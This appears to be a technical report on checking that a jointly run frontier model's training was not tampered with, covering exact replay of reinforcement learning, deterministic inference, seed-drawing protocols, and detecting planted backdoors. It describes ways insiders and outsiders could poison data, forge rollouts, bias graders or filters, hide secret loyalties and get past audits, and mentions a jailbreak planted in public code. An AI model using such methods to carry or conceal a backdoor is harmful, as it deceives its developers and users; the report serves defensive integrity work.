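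| Part of the run | What the record needs | Can a partner repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's text | Exact tokens, seeds, sampling settings and the version of the weights | Yes, with suitable software |
| Tool use | The starting environment, each command and each result | Yes, unless the result depends on the time or the outside world |
| Rewards from automatic tests | The test code and its results | Usually |
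| Rewards from a model | The grader's weights, prompt, seed and output | Yes, with suitable software |
| Rewards from people | Their choices and instructions | No |
| Choice of rollouts for each step | The batches in order, and all discarded rollouts | Only by following the record |

The record has to contain the tokens, not just the text, because software may convert the model's output to text and back between turns, which can split the same words into different tokens. LMSYS's system therefore keeps the original tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, it also records which experts processed each token during generation and uses the same experts in training. Storing the tokens takes little space. Reinforcement learning for the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model processed 18.7 billion tokens, or about 75 gigabytes at 4 bytes each, while one full checkpoint of that model, including Adam's optimizer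 state, would take about 450 gigabytes.

Timing is a bigger complication. Some rollouts take much longer than others, so many systems keep generating new ones while the training program updates the weights. In LMSYS's example run, with a model of 744 billion weights on 64 GPUs, the weights used for generation were on average 1.7 steps behind. A long rollout can begin under one version of the weights and finish under another. The order in which rollouts arrive also depends on the speed of the machines, so two untampered runs can train on different batches. A replay therefore has to use the recorded batches, and the record must also include which version of the weights produced each token.

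Few of the stored weights change in a single step, so keeping every version takes much less space if only the changes are saved. LMSYS's system can send only the changes to the machines that generate text, which in one run reduced each update from 62.4 gigabytes to about 0.8. At that rate, a thousand versions would take less than a terabyte instead of 62. These versions would be enough to regenerate the rollouts, but replaying the updates would still require checkpoints with the optimizer values.

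The choice of which rollouts to discard affects what the model learns. *DeepSeek-V4* describes how this could happen by accident. Machines are more likely to fail during a long answer than a short one, so restarting interrupted answers from scratch would teach the model to write shorter ones. DeepSeek's system avoids this by saving every token as the model generates it and resuming from the last one saved. An engineer could exploit the same effect by discarding successful rollouts that harm their government's interests and labeling them stale.

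DeepSeek's system also keeps an ordered log of every command the model runs in its sandboxes, the isolated computers where it attempts its tasks. The engineers can replay any session from this log, but a replay returns the stored results, including any false ones. A partner who wants to check the results has to rerun the commands in a fresh copy of the sandbox. This is practical for most programming tasks, but not for live web searches.

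Some feedback can't be repeated. For example, Cursor gives its users new versions of its model several times a day and uses their reactions as rewards. A partner could replay the resulting updates but couldn't collect the same reactions again from the same users in the same situations. Partners in a joint project who worry about tampering should avoid training on live feedback, or first collect it into a fixed data set that they can all inspect.

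DeepSeek distilled more than ten specialist models into its final model, which learned to match their predictions on text it had written itself. If someone had altered one of the specialists, an exact replay of the distillation would reproduce the altered model's influence, so each specialist needs its own replayable record.

### Replaying the updates or regenerating the rollouts

The replay that takes the least compute starts from a checkpoint, trains on the stored rollouts and rewards, and compares the resulting weights with those from the original run. It would reveal an unrecorded change to the training code, but not a forged rollout. An engineer could write a program with a hidden security flaw, store it as the model's own work and give it the full reward. The replay would train on the same forged program, so its weights would still match those from the original run.

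Regenerating the rollouts takes much more compute than replaying the updates alone. Morrison and colleagues found that generating a batch of rollouts for Olmo 3 took about eight times as long as training on that batch, and that generation used 87% of the energy in the larger reasoning model's post-training. The training chips were idle about three quarters of the time. A replay that skips generation therefore leaves most of the computation unchecked.

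Fixed seeds can make the rollouts cheaper to check. At each position, the model gives every possible next token v a probability pᵥ. The sampler in the inference program SGLang adds random noise gᵥ, calculated from a seed, and picks the token with the highest value of

log pᵥ + gᵥ

Suppose one token has a probability of 80% and another 20%. Their logarithms are −0.22 and −1.61. Adding noise of 0.10 to the first and 1.90 to the second gives totals of −0.12 and 0.29, so the sampler picks the less likely token, which has the higher total. Anyone with the same probabilities and the same seed will get the same token.

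A partner could then check a finished rollout without generating it again. It would run the whole text through the model in one pass to get the probabilities at every position, then test whether each token is the one the noise would have selected. Small rounding differences should change the selection only where two tokens have nearly equal totals, so a forged program would still fail at many positions. If the partner's computation matched the original exactly, the check would detect even a single replaced token.

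The engineer mustn't choose the seeds, because they could try many and keep the one that produces the answer they want. SGLang accepts a separate seed for each request. A project could calculate each seed from a public random number, the training step, the task and the attempt number.

### Making generation and training agree

Most reinforcement learning systems use one program to generate text and another to train. Both have the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and so calculate slightly different probabilities. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* explains why this matters with the simplest form of the update:

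θ ← θ + μ · R(a) · ∇ log p(a)

Here θ is the model's weights, μ the step size, a the sampled text, R(a) its reward and p(a) the probability the model gives that text. The formula assumes that the same model generates the text and calculates p(a). If the programs that do these two jobs give the text different probabilities, the model is in effect learning from text sampled from a slightly different model.

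Disagreement between the two programs can ruin a training run. *DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that with ordinary software, the two programs gave identical probabilities for only 1% to 48% of tokens, depending on the step. When a model with 1.5 billion weights was trained this way using a recipe known to be unstable, the average reward fell from 0.73 to 0.44 over about 200 steps. When the two programs agreed exactly, training remained stable and the reward reached 0.84. Developers therefore have a reason to want exact agreement even if they trust everyone involved.

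Repeating a run requires only deterministic programs and a record that fixes the timing. In September 2025, LMSYS combined SGLang with slime, an open reinforcement learning system, and got identical curves from two separate runs on Qwen3-8B. LMSYS used batch-invariant kernels for generation, an older attention program with a deterministic backward pass for training, and a fixed order for adding numbers across GPUs. At the time, the deterministic mode didn't support mixture-of-experts models. slime's *Reproducibility* now provides a script for repeating a small run, and vLLM's *Reproducibility* describes the same feature for a different inference program.

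Making the generating and training programs produce matching results is harder, partly because the generating program often splits each layer across several GPUs while the training program does not. The tensor-parallel method makes both programs add numbers in the same fixed tree order, however many GPUs share the work. With it, generation on four GPUs and training gave identical probabilities, but the method made generation 22% to 63% slower.

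Xin and colleagues reduced the slowdown by keeping the fast kernels. Many of these are already batch-invariant, but the software switches between them as the batch changes. Their method, Detent, analyses the rules for choosing a kernel and fixes the few values through which the batch can affect the choice. It had to fix six values for Llama-3.1-70B and nine for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights.

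| Method | What matched | Largest model trained | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang with slime | Two complete runs | 8 billion weights | Generation about 34% slower |
| Same tree on any number of GPUs | Generation and training | 1.7 billion weights | Generation 22% to 63% slower |
| Detent | Generation and training | 8 billion weights | Generation 3% slower per token; whole step up to 18% slower |

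Xin and colleagues also generated 512 seeded rollouts with each of three models, including Llama-3.1-70B. Every rollout was identical when repeated in different batches, and a single pass over the finished text gave the same probabilities as the original generation, as the one-pass check requires. Generation in this test was 13% to 16% slower than with ordinary software for the two larger models.

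These results hold only if both sides use the same kind of chip, the same software and the same fixed values. Xin and colleagues haven't yet tested long tasks with tools, which they name as their next target. LMSYS's newer system supports exact agreement between generation and training only for the Qwen 3 family. DeepSeek's kernels are meant to provide this agreement at frontier scale, but nobody has published an exact repeat of a frontier model's reinforcement learning.

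### Re-running with different seeds, labels and graders

Members can also repeat post-training independently, with their own seeds, labels or graders, and compare how the finished models behave. This can take much more computing than a replay, because a new recipe needs tuning. For Olmo 3, experiments and failed runs made up more than 91% of the computing in every post-training stage. A member that developed its own recipe from scratch might therefore use over ten times as much computing as one that repeated only the final run.

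Re-runs can differ a lot even when nobody has tampered with them. The developers of the tensor-parallel method trained a small model on school mathematics problems with the same recipe and three kinds of arithmetic. The finished models solved 60%, 68% and 73% of the problems on the first try. The model did better the more closely generation and training agreed, so the differences weren't pure chance.

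Testing also adds variation. In a test by Xin and colleagues using ordinary software, a change in server load alone changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 mathematics problems. The partners can remove this variation by testing all the models with the same deterministic software.

To decide what is suspicious, the partners first need to know how much honest runs vary. If n honest runs have an average score m and a standard deviation s, and the scores follow a bell curve, another honest run should fall in this range 95% of the time:

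m ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

The factor t is larger when there are fewer runs. If the three scores above came from ordinary re-runs, m would be 67%, s 6.6% and t 4.3, so a score anywhere from 34% to nearly 100% would be unremarkable. With nine runs and the same spread, the range would narrow to 16 points either side of the average. A backdoor is unlikely to move an overall score by that much, and may not move it at all.

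The partners should therefore compare narrower behaviours, such as how often each model puts a security flaw into code for a particular ministry. If eight models do so in 1% to 3% of programs and the ninth does so in 15%, the partners should investigate the ninth. The partner that trained it should first repeat the run with a new seed. If the high rate recurs, the cause is probably in that partner's data, labels or graders, and replacing them one at a time should show which.

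Testing many behaviours also produces many false alarms. With 200 behaviours, nine models and a 5% false-alarm rate, about 90 results would look unusual by chance. The partners should choose their tests and thresholds before they see the results, much as Hatta suggests for numerical tolerances. They should then retest any unusual result on new prompts.

Independent labels make some kinds of tampering harder to see. People in different countries honestly disagree most about politics, and a member might also want to add a secret slant there. To look for a political slant, it would be better for members to check one set of labels together, all train on it, and change only the seeds and graders.

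### If the base model was already altered

Every member's re-run starts from the same base model, so a backdoor planted during pretraining may pass to all nine finished models without making any of them stand out. In the RTTD tests, honest providers who continued training a model with an existing backdoor triggered no alarm. Likewise, anyone who repeated Cursor's post-training could confirm what Cursor did, but not that Moonshot's base model was free of backdoors.

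Further training may weaken a backdoor in the base model, but a clean recipe doesn't guarantee this. An altered base model can also interfere with the re-run if it writes the example answers or, as in DeepSeek's method, grades its own attempts. A member who wants an independent check should take the examples and graders from a different base model. The partners still need to replay the pretraining of the base model they share.

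## What can an exact replay not reveal?

An exact replay can show that the recorded weights follow from the recorded inputs, but it can't show whether someone tampered with those inputs beforehand, because tampered inputs also produce the same weights every time. If someone poisoned the data before the partners fixed it with a hash, every replayed segment will still match the record bit for bit.

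Suppose a partner initially sees a 5% chance that someone planted something in the inputs and a separate 5% chance that someone tampered with the run. The partner then replays the whole run, and everything matches. This rules out tampering with the run, but it is no evidence about the inputs, so the chance that they are poisoned is still 5%.

### How little poison is enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) made the best-known measurement in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. The documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on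 more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's data. In a data set of 33 trillion tokens, like DeepSeek's, they would make up one token in 79 million. It is unknown whether they would still work there, since published pretraining experiments of this kind seem to stop at models with 13 billion weights.

This was also a very simple backdoor, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether it would survive post-training. In a related experiment, they trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the behaviour. Other behaviours may need more poisoned samples. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), a backdoor took hold fairly suddenly between 640 and 832 poisoned samples.

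A later experiment tested whether a more dangerous backdoor would survive post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that types commands into a computer. When a certain company's name appeared in a file path, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of the test prompts, compared with 52% for the middle model and 13% for the smallest. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well on ordinary tests as agents trained on clean data.

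That experiment used about 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the command appeared on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. So the 250-document result doesn't show that 250 documents could plant any behaviour in any model. But even 500,000 documents are a small part of a frontier data set, and the attack worked better on larger models.

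Hu and colleagues also found that the backdoor hardly showed in the base models until fine-tuning had taught them to act as agents. Members of a joint project who tested their shared base model only before post-training could therefore miss such a backdoor, and then make it appear through post-training that no one had tampered with.

Donaghy and colleagues cite the 250-document result as a reason for exact replay, since an approximate check could easily miss such a small addition. This reason holds only if the documents are missing from the declared data.

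### Other inputs that replay repeats

Someone could also misuse inputs other than data. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) contains an early list of what a trainer should record. Recording these inputs lets a replay use the same ones, including any that are bad.

**Data order.** Harmless documents can have a harmful effect in the wrong order, because each update depends on the weights at that moment. Choi and colleagues cite research in which an attacker rearranged ordinary training examples so that their updates pushed the weights in a chosen direction. A replay follows the recorded order, so it produces the same weights and does not reveal the attack.

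Replay would catch a mismatch between the declared data order and the actual one, which can happen by accident. The PolyPythias are versions of a small language model that differ in their starting weights, their data order or both, so that researchers can study the effect of each separately. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) checked which rare tokens each model had not yet been trained on at a given point, and found that three of the models did not have the data orders listed in their documentation.

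**Seeds and starting weights.** An engineer who can choose the seed can repeat the training with different seeds and keep the result they like best. If one run in 20 produces a model that leans the way they want, 20 runs give them a 64% chance of at least one such model. It would be far too expensive to repeat a whole pretraining run this way, but not a short stage of post-training.

**Filters.** Developers discard much of the raw text they collect, using programs that remove duplicates, spam and low-quality pages. If the record begins with the finished data set, a replay does not rerun these programs. An engineer could change them to let certain documents through, or to remove accurate reporting about their own government, and the replay would not reveal it.

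**Graders.** A grader that slightly prefers answers favourable to one country will give the same scores in the replay as in the original run.

**Synthetic data.** If someone has altered the model that writes the training examples, the examples may pass its faults on to the new model. Reading the examples may not reveal this, because a model can pick up a trait from another model's text that seems unrelated to it, an effect called subliminal learning. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) warns that an attacker with access to a half-trained model might use an improved version of this effect to write innocent-looking data for the rest of the run.

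An exact replay cannot reveal tampering that is visible in the training code but that reviewers miss. For example, a rule for weighting the training examples may look like a routine improvement and still give one source far more influence than the reviewers realise. Every partner would compile the same code, get the same binary and reproduce the same weights.

### What a fixed record makes possible

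Replay is still useful against poisoned inputs. Without it, someone could train on secret documents, replace a checkpoint and leave nothing to examine. With a complete replay, anything that shaped the weights has to be in a record that the partners hold and nobody can change. Donaghy and colleagues similarly write that an audit reveals what went into a model, though it doesn't remove the model's biases.

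This favours the partners because, as Souly and colleagues point out, an attacker has to choose the poisoned samples before the defender inspects the data and the model. The attacker's documents have to get past today's filters and every tool the partners may have in five years. If the partners do find something, they can look up who supplied it, check everything else from the same supplier and train again without it. These risks may deter a government from trying to poison the data.

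Forethought also considers complete records very important. Its note discusses three safeguards: preventing anyone from swapping a deployed model, auditing the finished model, and keeping a tamper-proof record of all the training data. Forethought argues that defenders have a strong advantage with all three, and a much weaker position without the data record. It suspects that frontier companies currently have only the audits.

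Searching the training data can also find poisoning that testing the model misses. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rated training samples for how concerning they looked. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven samples with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one in three of the top-rated samples was. In one setting, five methods that used only the finished models' outputs detected the secret loyalty at most 3.3% of the time.

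A frontier data set is a much harder case. If documents average 1,000 tokens, 33 trillion tokens make 33 billion documents. A monitor that wrongly flagged one clean document in a million would flag 33,000 of them. Even if it also found all 250 poisoned ones, only about one flagged document in 130 would be poisoned. A hundred people reading 50 documents a day each could still check them all in a week. But if the monitor wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand, they would need almost 20 years. Computation is less of a problem, because a monitor with a hundredth as many active weights as the trained model could read the whole data set with about 0.3% of the computation used in training.

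A search after training doesn't have to find every poisoned document. A filter must remove most of them to prevent a backdoor, but an investigator may need only one to find the others, if they share a trigger or a supplier. If the model misbehaves in use, the partners can also search the record for whatever triggered the behavior.

There are several ways this could fail, though:

- Gibberish is easy to spot, but the most effective documents in the experiment by Hu and colleagues read like ordinary technical writing.
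- A trigger made of common words would turn up in many innocent documents. Souly and colleagues also cite a method that trains a model to respond to a trigger that never appears in its data.
- Testing a suspicious file on its own can be misleading. In one experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), models trained only on the poisoned examples never learned the hidden behaviour. Mixed with 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned ones were enough to make a model answer a user called Michael in German, although 400 were not.
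- The supplier may be a stranger. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories, which DeepSeek then used to train its R1 model. The text let users get around the model's safety rules. Nobody at DeepSeek had to be involved.

The record therefore deters a partner's own staff much better than it deters outsiders. It might even lead the partners to the wrong culprit if an outsider plants documents that seem to come from one of their governments.

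### Drawing the random numbers together

The partners can reduce the number of inputs they have to take on trust. They can draw random numbers in a way that lets nobody choose them and rerun any program that prepared inputs. The remaining inputs are human choices, which the partners can agree on in advance and sign for.

Random numbers are the easiest to deal with. Choi and colleagues calculate the seed from the hash of the data set and a 32-bit number chosen by the trainer, so that the trainer can run several experiments on the same data. This leaves about 4.3 billion seeds to choose from. A joint project should replace the trainer's number with one that nobody controls:

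1. The partners fix the data set and publish its hash, D.
2. Each partner picks a secret random number and publishes only its hash.
3. All the partners reveal their numbers, r₁ to r₉ if there are nine of them, and check them against the hashes.
4. They wait for the next number from a public randomness beacon, b, and calculate the seed.

seed = H(D, r₁, …, r₉, b)

The order of these steps matters. If the partners revealed their numbers without publishing hashes first, the last one could choose a number that produced a convenient seed. Without the beacon, the last partner could work out the seed before anyone else and refuse to reveal its number if it didn't like the result. If the data could still be changed, whoever supplied it could keep changing a comma in one document until a favourable seed came up. Even if the beacon's operators are dishonest, the seed is unpredictable as long as one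 partner's number is truly random.

The project should draw one seed for each stage of the data and keep it if the run restarts. Otherwise, anyone able to crash the cluster could get a new seed.

A joint draw determines the starting weights, the order of the documents within each stage and random choices such as dropout. This also makes it harder for an attacker to tailor a document to the model's weights at a particular step, because the attacker can't know when the model will train on it. But a joint draw doesn't protect against ordinary poisoning, since Souly and colleagues placed their poisoned documents at random and the backdoor still formed. It also doesn't cover deliberate decisions about order, such as saving most of the mathematics for the end of training.

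### Re-running the data preparation

To check the filters, the partners need a frozen copy of the raw sources, because web pages change and disappear. They also need the filtering code, its settings and the weights of any model it uses to score documents. Each partner can then run the filters on its own machines and compare hashes of the finished files. If someone added 250 documents after filtering, or removed some, the hashes of the affected files won't match.

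Scoring models can cause false alarms, because a rounding difference on another chip can push a document's score across the filter's cutoff. The partners can score documents with deterministic software, or record the decision for every document close to the cutoff and review those decisions separately. They should re-run the filters on all the data, since a sample could easily miss a single poisoned file.

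Re-running the data filters can't reveal poison that was already in the raw sources. Banerjee and Aarne's report opens with a fictional attack in which Chinese agents work out what a company's filters let through, then flood public code repositories with material that would pass. Re-running those filters faithfully would let the same material through again.

Forethought suggests keeping details of the filters from most people, so that an attacker can't practise against them. This is awkward for a joint project, because every partner has to know the filters to re-run them. The partners could share one set of filters that everyone can re-run, and then each search the data privately with its own tools. A partner that finds something could ask the others to remove it before they finalise the data set. An attacker from one member state would then have to get past eight searches it knows nothing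 about.

The same approach works for graders and synthetic data. The partners can replay a grader's training and regenerate the examples that a model wrote. They then have to trace what went into each of those models, and into any models behind them, until they reach human judgements, raw text or an outside company's model, whose training they can't repeat. A project can keep this chain short by generating its synthetic data with models it has trained itself. Forethought recommends tracking and vetting the origin of any text generated while a model is still in training before adding it to the training data.

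### Agreeing on the recipe and signing for inputs

Some inputs are decisions, such as which websites to include, how much weight to give each language, and what counts as a good answer. No calculation can show that these decisions were made honestly. The partners can at least settle them before the run, when nobody knows exactly what effect a small change would have. The agreed recipe should also include rules for decisions made during the run, such as when to skip a batch or lower the step size.

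The recipe must also be tied to the rest of the record. In the system built by Xia and colleagues, the client and the provider publish a signed specification, and every step's entry contains the specification's fingerprint. When the researchers removed this fingerprint in a test, a provider could swap the base model without detection. When they removed the link between each entry and its batch, a provider could use data the client had never approved.

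For every input, the record should also name the person who supplied it and a reviewer from another member state who approved it. This makes it much easier to investigate a suspicious document and gives reviewers a reason to read carefully. However, a signature shows which key was used, not necessarily who used it. In Banerjee and Aarne's fictional attack, the agents get into the company by stealing its engineers' logins. Requiring two signatures from different countries would make this harder, though two honest people can still approve something neither understands.

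| Input | What the partners can do | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights, data order and other random choices | Draw the seed together | Deliberate ordering of whole stages |
| Filtering | Re-run the filters from a frozen copy of the sources | Rules that let poison through |
| Public web pages | Record where each came from and who approved the source | Poison from outsiders |
| Data supplied by a member | Require a named supplier and a reviewer from another state | Poison that the reviewer misses |
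| Graders and synthetic data | Replay the training of the models behind them and regenerate the text | Human labels and outside models |
| Code and settings | Agree on them before the run, with named reviewers | Harmful effects that nobody notices |

A joint draw takes almost no effort, and re-running the filters should take little computing compared with training, so a project has no good reason to skip either. Raw text is the biggest remaining problem. Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web pages, which would leave an outsider fewer places to plant documents but would also leave the project with less data. A partner could also train a second model on different text, and that model would not inherit poison found only in the original data.

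## Would retraining with different inputs reveal more?

Retraining with different inputs could reveal tampering that an exact replay would copy. Suppose an engineer poisoned a news archive in the original training data, and a partner trained a second model on an archive it collected itself. The second model would lack the backdoor, so the two models would behave differently when the trigger appeared. This difference would be hard to identify because models trained without tampering also differ from each other, and on far more prompts than a backdoor would affect.

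RTTD repeats short stretches of a run, starting from weights the project already has. A second run from scratch costs about as much as the first, but it can't inherit a backdoor that someone planted earlier in the original run.

### How much honest models differ

The most thorough measurements come from van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, who compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. Only the seed changed between runs, and with it the starting weights and the make-up of the batches. Models of the same size usually had similar overall scores but often gave different answers to the same question. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa:

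κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and c is the share expected by chance. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, the models agreed on 62.5% of the questions. Two of the 50 runs also had unusual scores, and a partner who saw only those scores might have suspected tampering, but both runs had loss spikes.

Average scores vary less than individual answers. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs with different starting weights and data orders had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, but their scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports strong variation on some tests among models with 1.3 billion weights, even when only the starting weights changed.

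*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares five of the ten runs at each size to see which predictions differ most. The models agreed best on common words and on function words such as "the". On rare tokens, the finished models disagreed more than they had before training. This is a problem for anyone looking for a backdoor, since its trigger is likely to be rare. More encouragingly, the larger models grew more alike late in training, while the smallest did not.

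### The smallest tampering a comparison could detect

If honest models' scores have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of √2 × s, so they will differ by more than about 2.8s only 5% of the time. For the three averages above, s is 0.25 points, so a difference would have to be at least 0.7 points to be distinguishable from this normal variation. A backdoor whose trigger appears in one question in a million can change the average by at most 0.0001 points, which is 7,000 times smaller than that threshold.

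An experiment in *TARE* (2026) fits this estimate. *TARE* retrained a 7-billion-weight model eight times with a backdoor and eight times without. Before any attempt to remove the backdoor, the average gap between the two groups on a general knowledge test was 0.04 points, well within the margin of error.

If the partners compared individual answers, they would need about 3 million questions to have a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. If the models disagreed as often as those in *PolyPythias*, this would produce more than a million disagreements unrelated to tampering. The partners would have to filter out most of these automatically and look only for serious ones, such as a security flaw in only one model's code.

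### Comparing answers and predictions

Language models can do much of this searching. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chats. Another model described how each pair of answers differed. Their software then grouped similar descriptions and checked them on 500 new prompts.

In one test, the search found that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, even though it did so on only 3.4% of the new prompts. In another, it missed that a model had learned to assume its user was a woman, because the assumption never showed in the model's answers. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a similar search that proposes differences from one set of prompts and tests them statistically on another,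 which reduces false alarms.

A model's next-token probabilities can reveal changes that don't show in its answers. Diff Mining runs a suspect model and a reference model on 1,000 ordinary texts and notes which tokens the suspect model favours more. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that this reveals what a model was fine-tuned to do, even when the relevant examples were hidden among normal-looking data. But *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the method can detect a backdoor only if the backdoor changes the model's probabilities on text without the trigger. Kempf and colleagues' own search for tokens on which two models differed mostly found differences in formatting.

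### Comparing weights and internal features

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method for finding unknown triggers without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, then calculates how strongly the change affects each token in the vocabulary. Ordinary fine-tuning also affects some tokens strongly, so the method compares the results with those for a few clean fine-tunes of the same base. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, the highest-ranked token was part of the trigger. However, an attacker who knew the test could defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

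This subtraction makes sense only if both models come from the same base. In models with different starting weights, weights in the same position generally have different functions. The method could still be useful to partners who each post-train a shared base model, since each could use the others' versions as clean references. Khilar makes no claims for models much larger than a billion weights. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) describes another method, which identified hidden behaviours from changes in the weights but couldn't recover their triggers.

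Comparing separately trained models requires a method that doesn't match weights one by one. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used a crosscoder, a small network trained to describe the internal activity of two models with one list of features. They reserved some features for each model and let both use the rest. They then strengthened or weakened individual features to see how the model's behaviour changed.

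Researchers comparing Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B found a feature in Qwen for agreeing with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Earlier work had led them to expect political differences. In a second comparison, they found a feature they hadn't known about, which makes the open model GPT-OSS-20B refuse to reproduce copyrighted text.

Most of the features assigned to only one model didn't reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour, so investigators would have to check many of them. The results also varied when Jiralerspong and Bricken repeated the analysis with other settings and seeds. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs, the American one in four, and narrower features, such as one about Taiwan, in only two or three.

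Researchers have found planted differences without knowing the trigger, but only by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model. Nobody seems to have planted a backdoor in one of two separately pretrained language models and then found it by comparing them. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested known differences only in a toy model. A crosscoder may miss a backdoor if the text it learns from never contains the trigger.

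Gaperon-8B is a good model for such a test because it learned a harmless backdoor in pretraining. Nine tokens of Latin make it switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that the trigger's signal travels separately from the features the model normally uses to represent languages, so searching the model's middle layers for signs of French would miss the backdoor.

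### Which inputs to change

A retrained model can expose tampering only in the inputs that the second party replaces.

| What changes | Tampering it could expose | Tampering it would repeat | Honest variation measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the seed | A seed or data order chosen for its effect | Poisoned data and altered code | Average scores up to 0.5 points apart in three runs |
| Only the data source | Documents planted in the original source | Altered code, and poison found in both sources | Average scores 0.1 to 0.4 points apart |
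| Only the software | Hidden changes in the training code | Poisoned data | About 0.2 nats, with a different number format |
| Everything | Tampering with any of the project's own inputs | Poison from public pages that both parties use | No comparable figure |

A second party might as well change both the starting weights and the data order when it retrains, because keeping one of them fixed doesn't make honestly trained models much more alike. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of the prediction error was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did.

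*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares models trained on random samples of two web data sets, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. The models' average scores differed by 0.4 points at 1.3 billion weights and by less than 0.1 at 3.3 billion. But both data sets come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so a poisoned page could be in both. A partner that wants independent data therefore has to check where the documents came from.

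Changing all the inputs at once exposes the most kinds of tampering but makes it hardest to tell what caused a difference. The partners could make one full-size comparison this way, then use smaller runs to change the inputs one at a time. It is best to keep the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because, as Fehlauer and colleagues note, next-token probabilities aren't directly comparable between models that split text differently.

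### Why the starting weights should differ

New starting weights also make it harder for a hidden trait to pass from the first model to the second, which could happen if the second party used the first project's model to write or grade its training data. When Cloud and colleagues demonstrated subliminal learning in 2025, a model's preference for an animal passed to another model through data that never mentioned the animal. They found no such transfer between models with different starting weights. In theory, if two models started from the same weights, training one on the other's outputs makes it more like the other.

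*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* has since shown that different starting weights reduce the risk but don't remove it. In the experiments, a small model that had learned to prefer an animal wrote lists of numbers, and other models were trained on them. The table shows how often these models' preference for the animal rose above that of every model trained on neutral lists, and the typical rise in those cases.

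| What the two Pythia models shared | Share of runs with a clear rise | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35 percentage points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

In a second family of models, OLMo, sharing only the starting weights led to no more transfer than sharing neither the weights nor the training data. When the second model learned from the first one's full next-token probabilities, using two copies of the same model did not consistently increase transfer. Banerjee and Aarne's statement that subliminal learning works only between models with the same base is therefore too strong. The second party should avoid training on anything the first model has written or graded.

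Researchers also disagree about how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that it disappears when all of a model's weights are trained, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found it in a model with 160 million weights trained this way.

The partners should also check that the starting weights differ. Some PolyPythias variants that were supposed to have their own starting weights turned out to share them. Comparing hashes of the starting weights would have revealed this at once.

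### Small models as stand-ins

Training cost is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a model with 1% of the weights, trained on the same data, would cost about 1% as much. For 10% of the cost of the main run, the partners could train ten small models, each without one supplier's data, and look for a behaviour that disappears when that data is left out. They could also repeat a small run with many seeds to measure how much the results vary without tampering.

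These models should be trained on the whole data set. A small model might learn a backdoor from the same 250 documents as a large one, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, but a random 1% sample of the data would contain only two or three of those documents.

Even then, a small model may not learn what a large one learns. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted worked far less often in their smallest agent than in their largest. Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 models in which the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data more quickly. A clean result from a small model is therefore weak evidence that a frontier model is clean.

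Forethought proposes testing another kind of stand-in, a smaller model trained to imitate the large one on text without the trigger. If the smaller model learns the large model's ordinary behaviour but not its backdoor, the two models' predictions should differ more when the trigger appears. Subliminal learning is a possible obstacle, because a model trained to imitate another's probabilities may also pick up its hidden traits.

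### Letting two models check each other's work

Two independently trained models may be more useful after deployment, when nobody has to guess the trigger. An attacker must supply it to use the backdoor, and the second model can then examine the same request and the first model's answer. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers for this reason.

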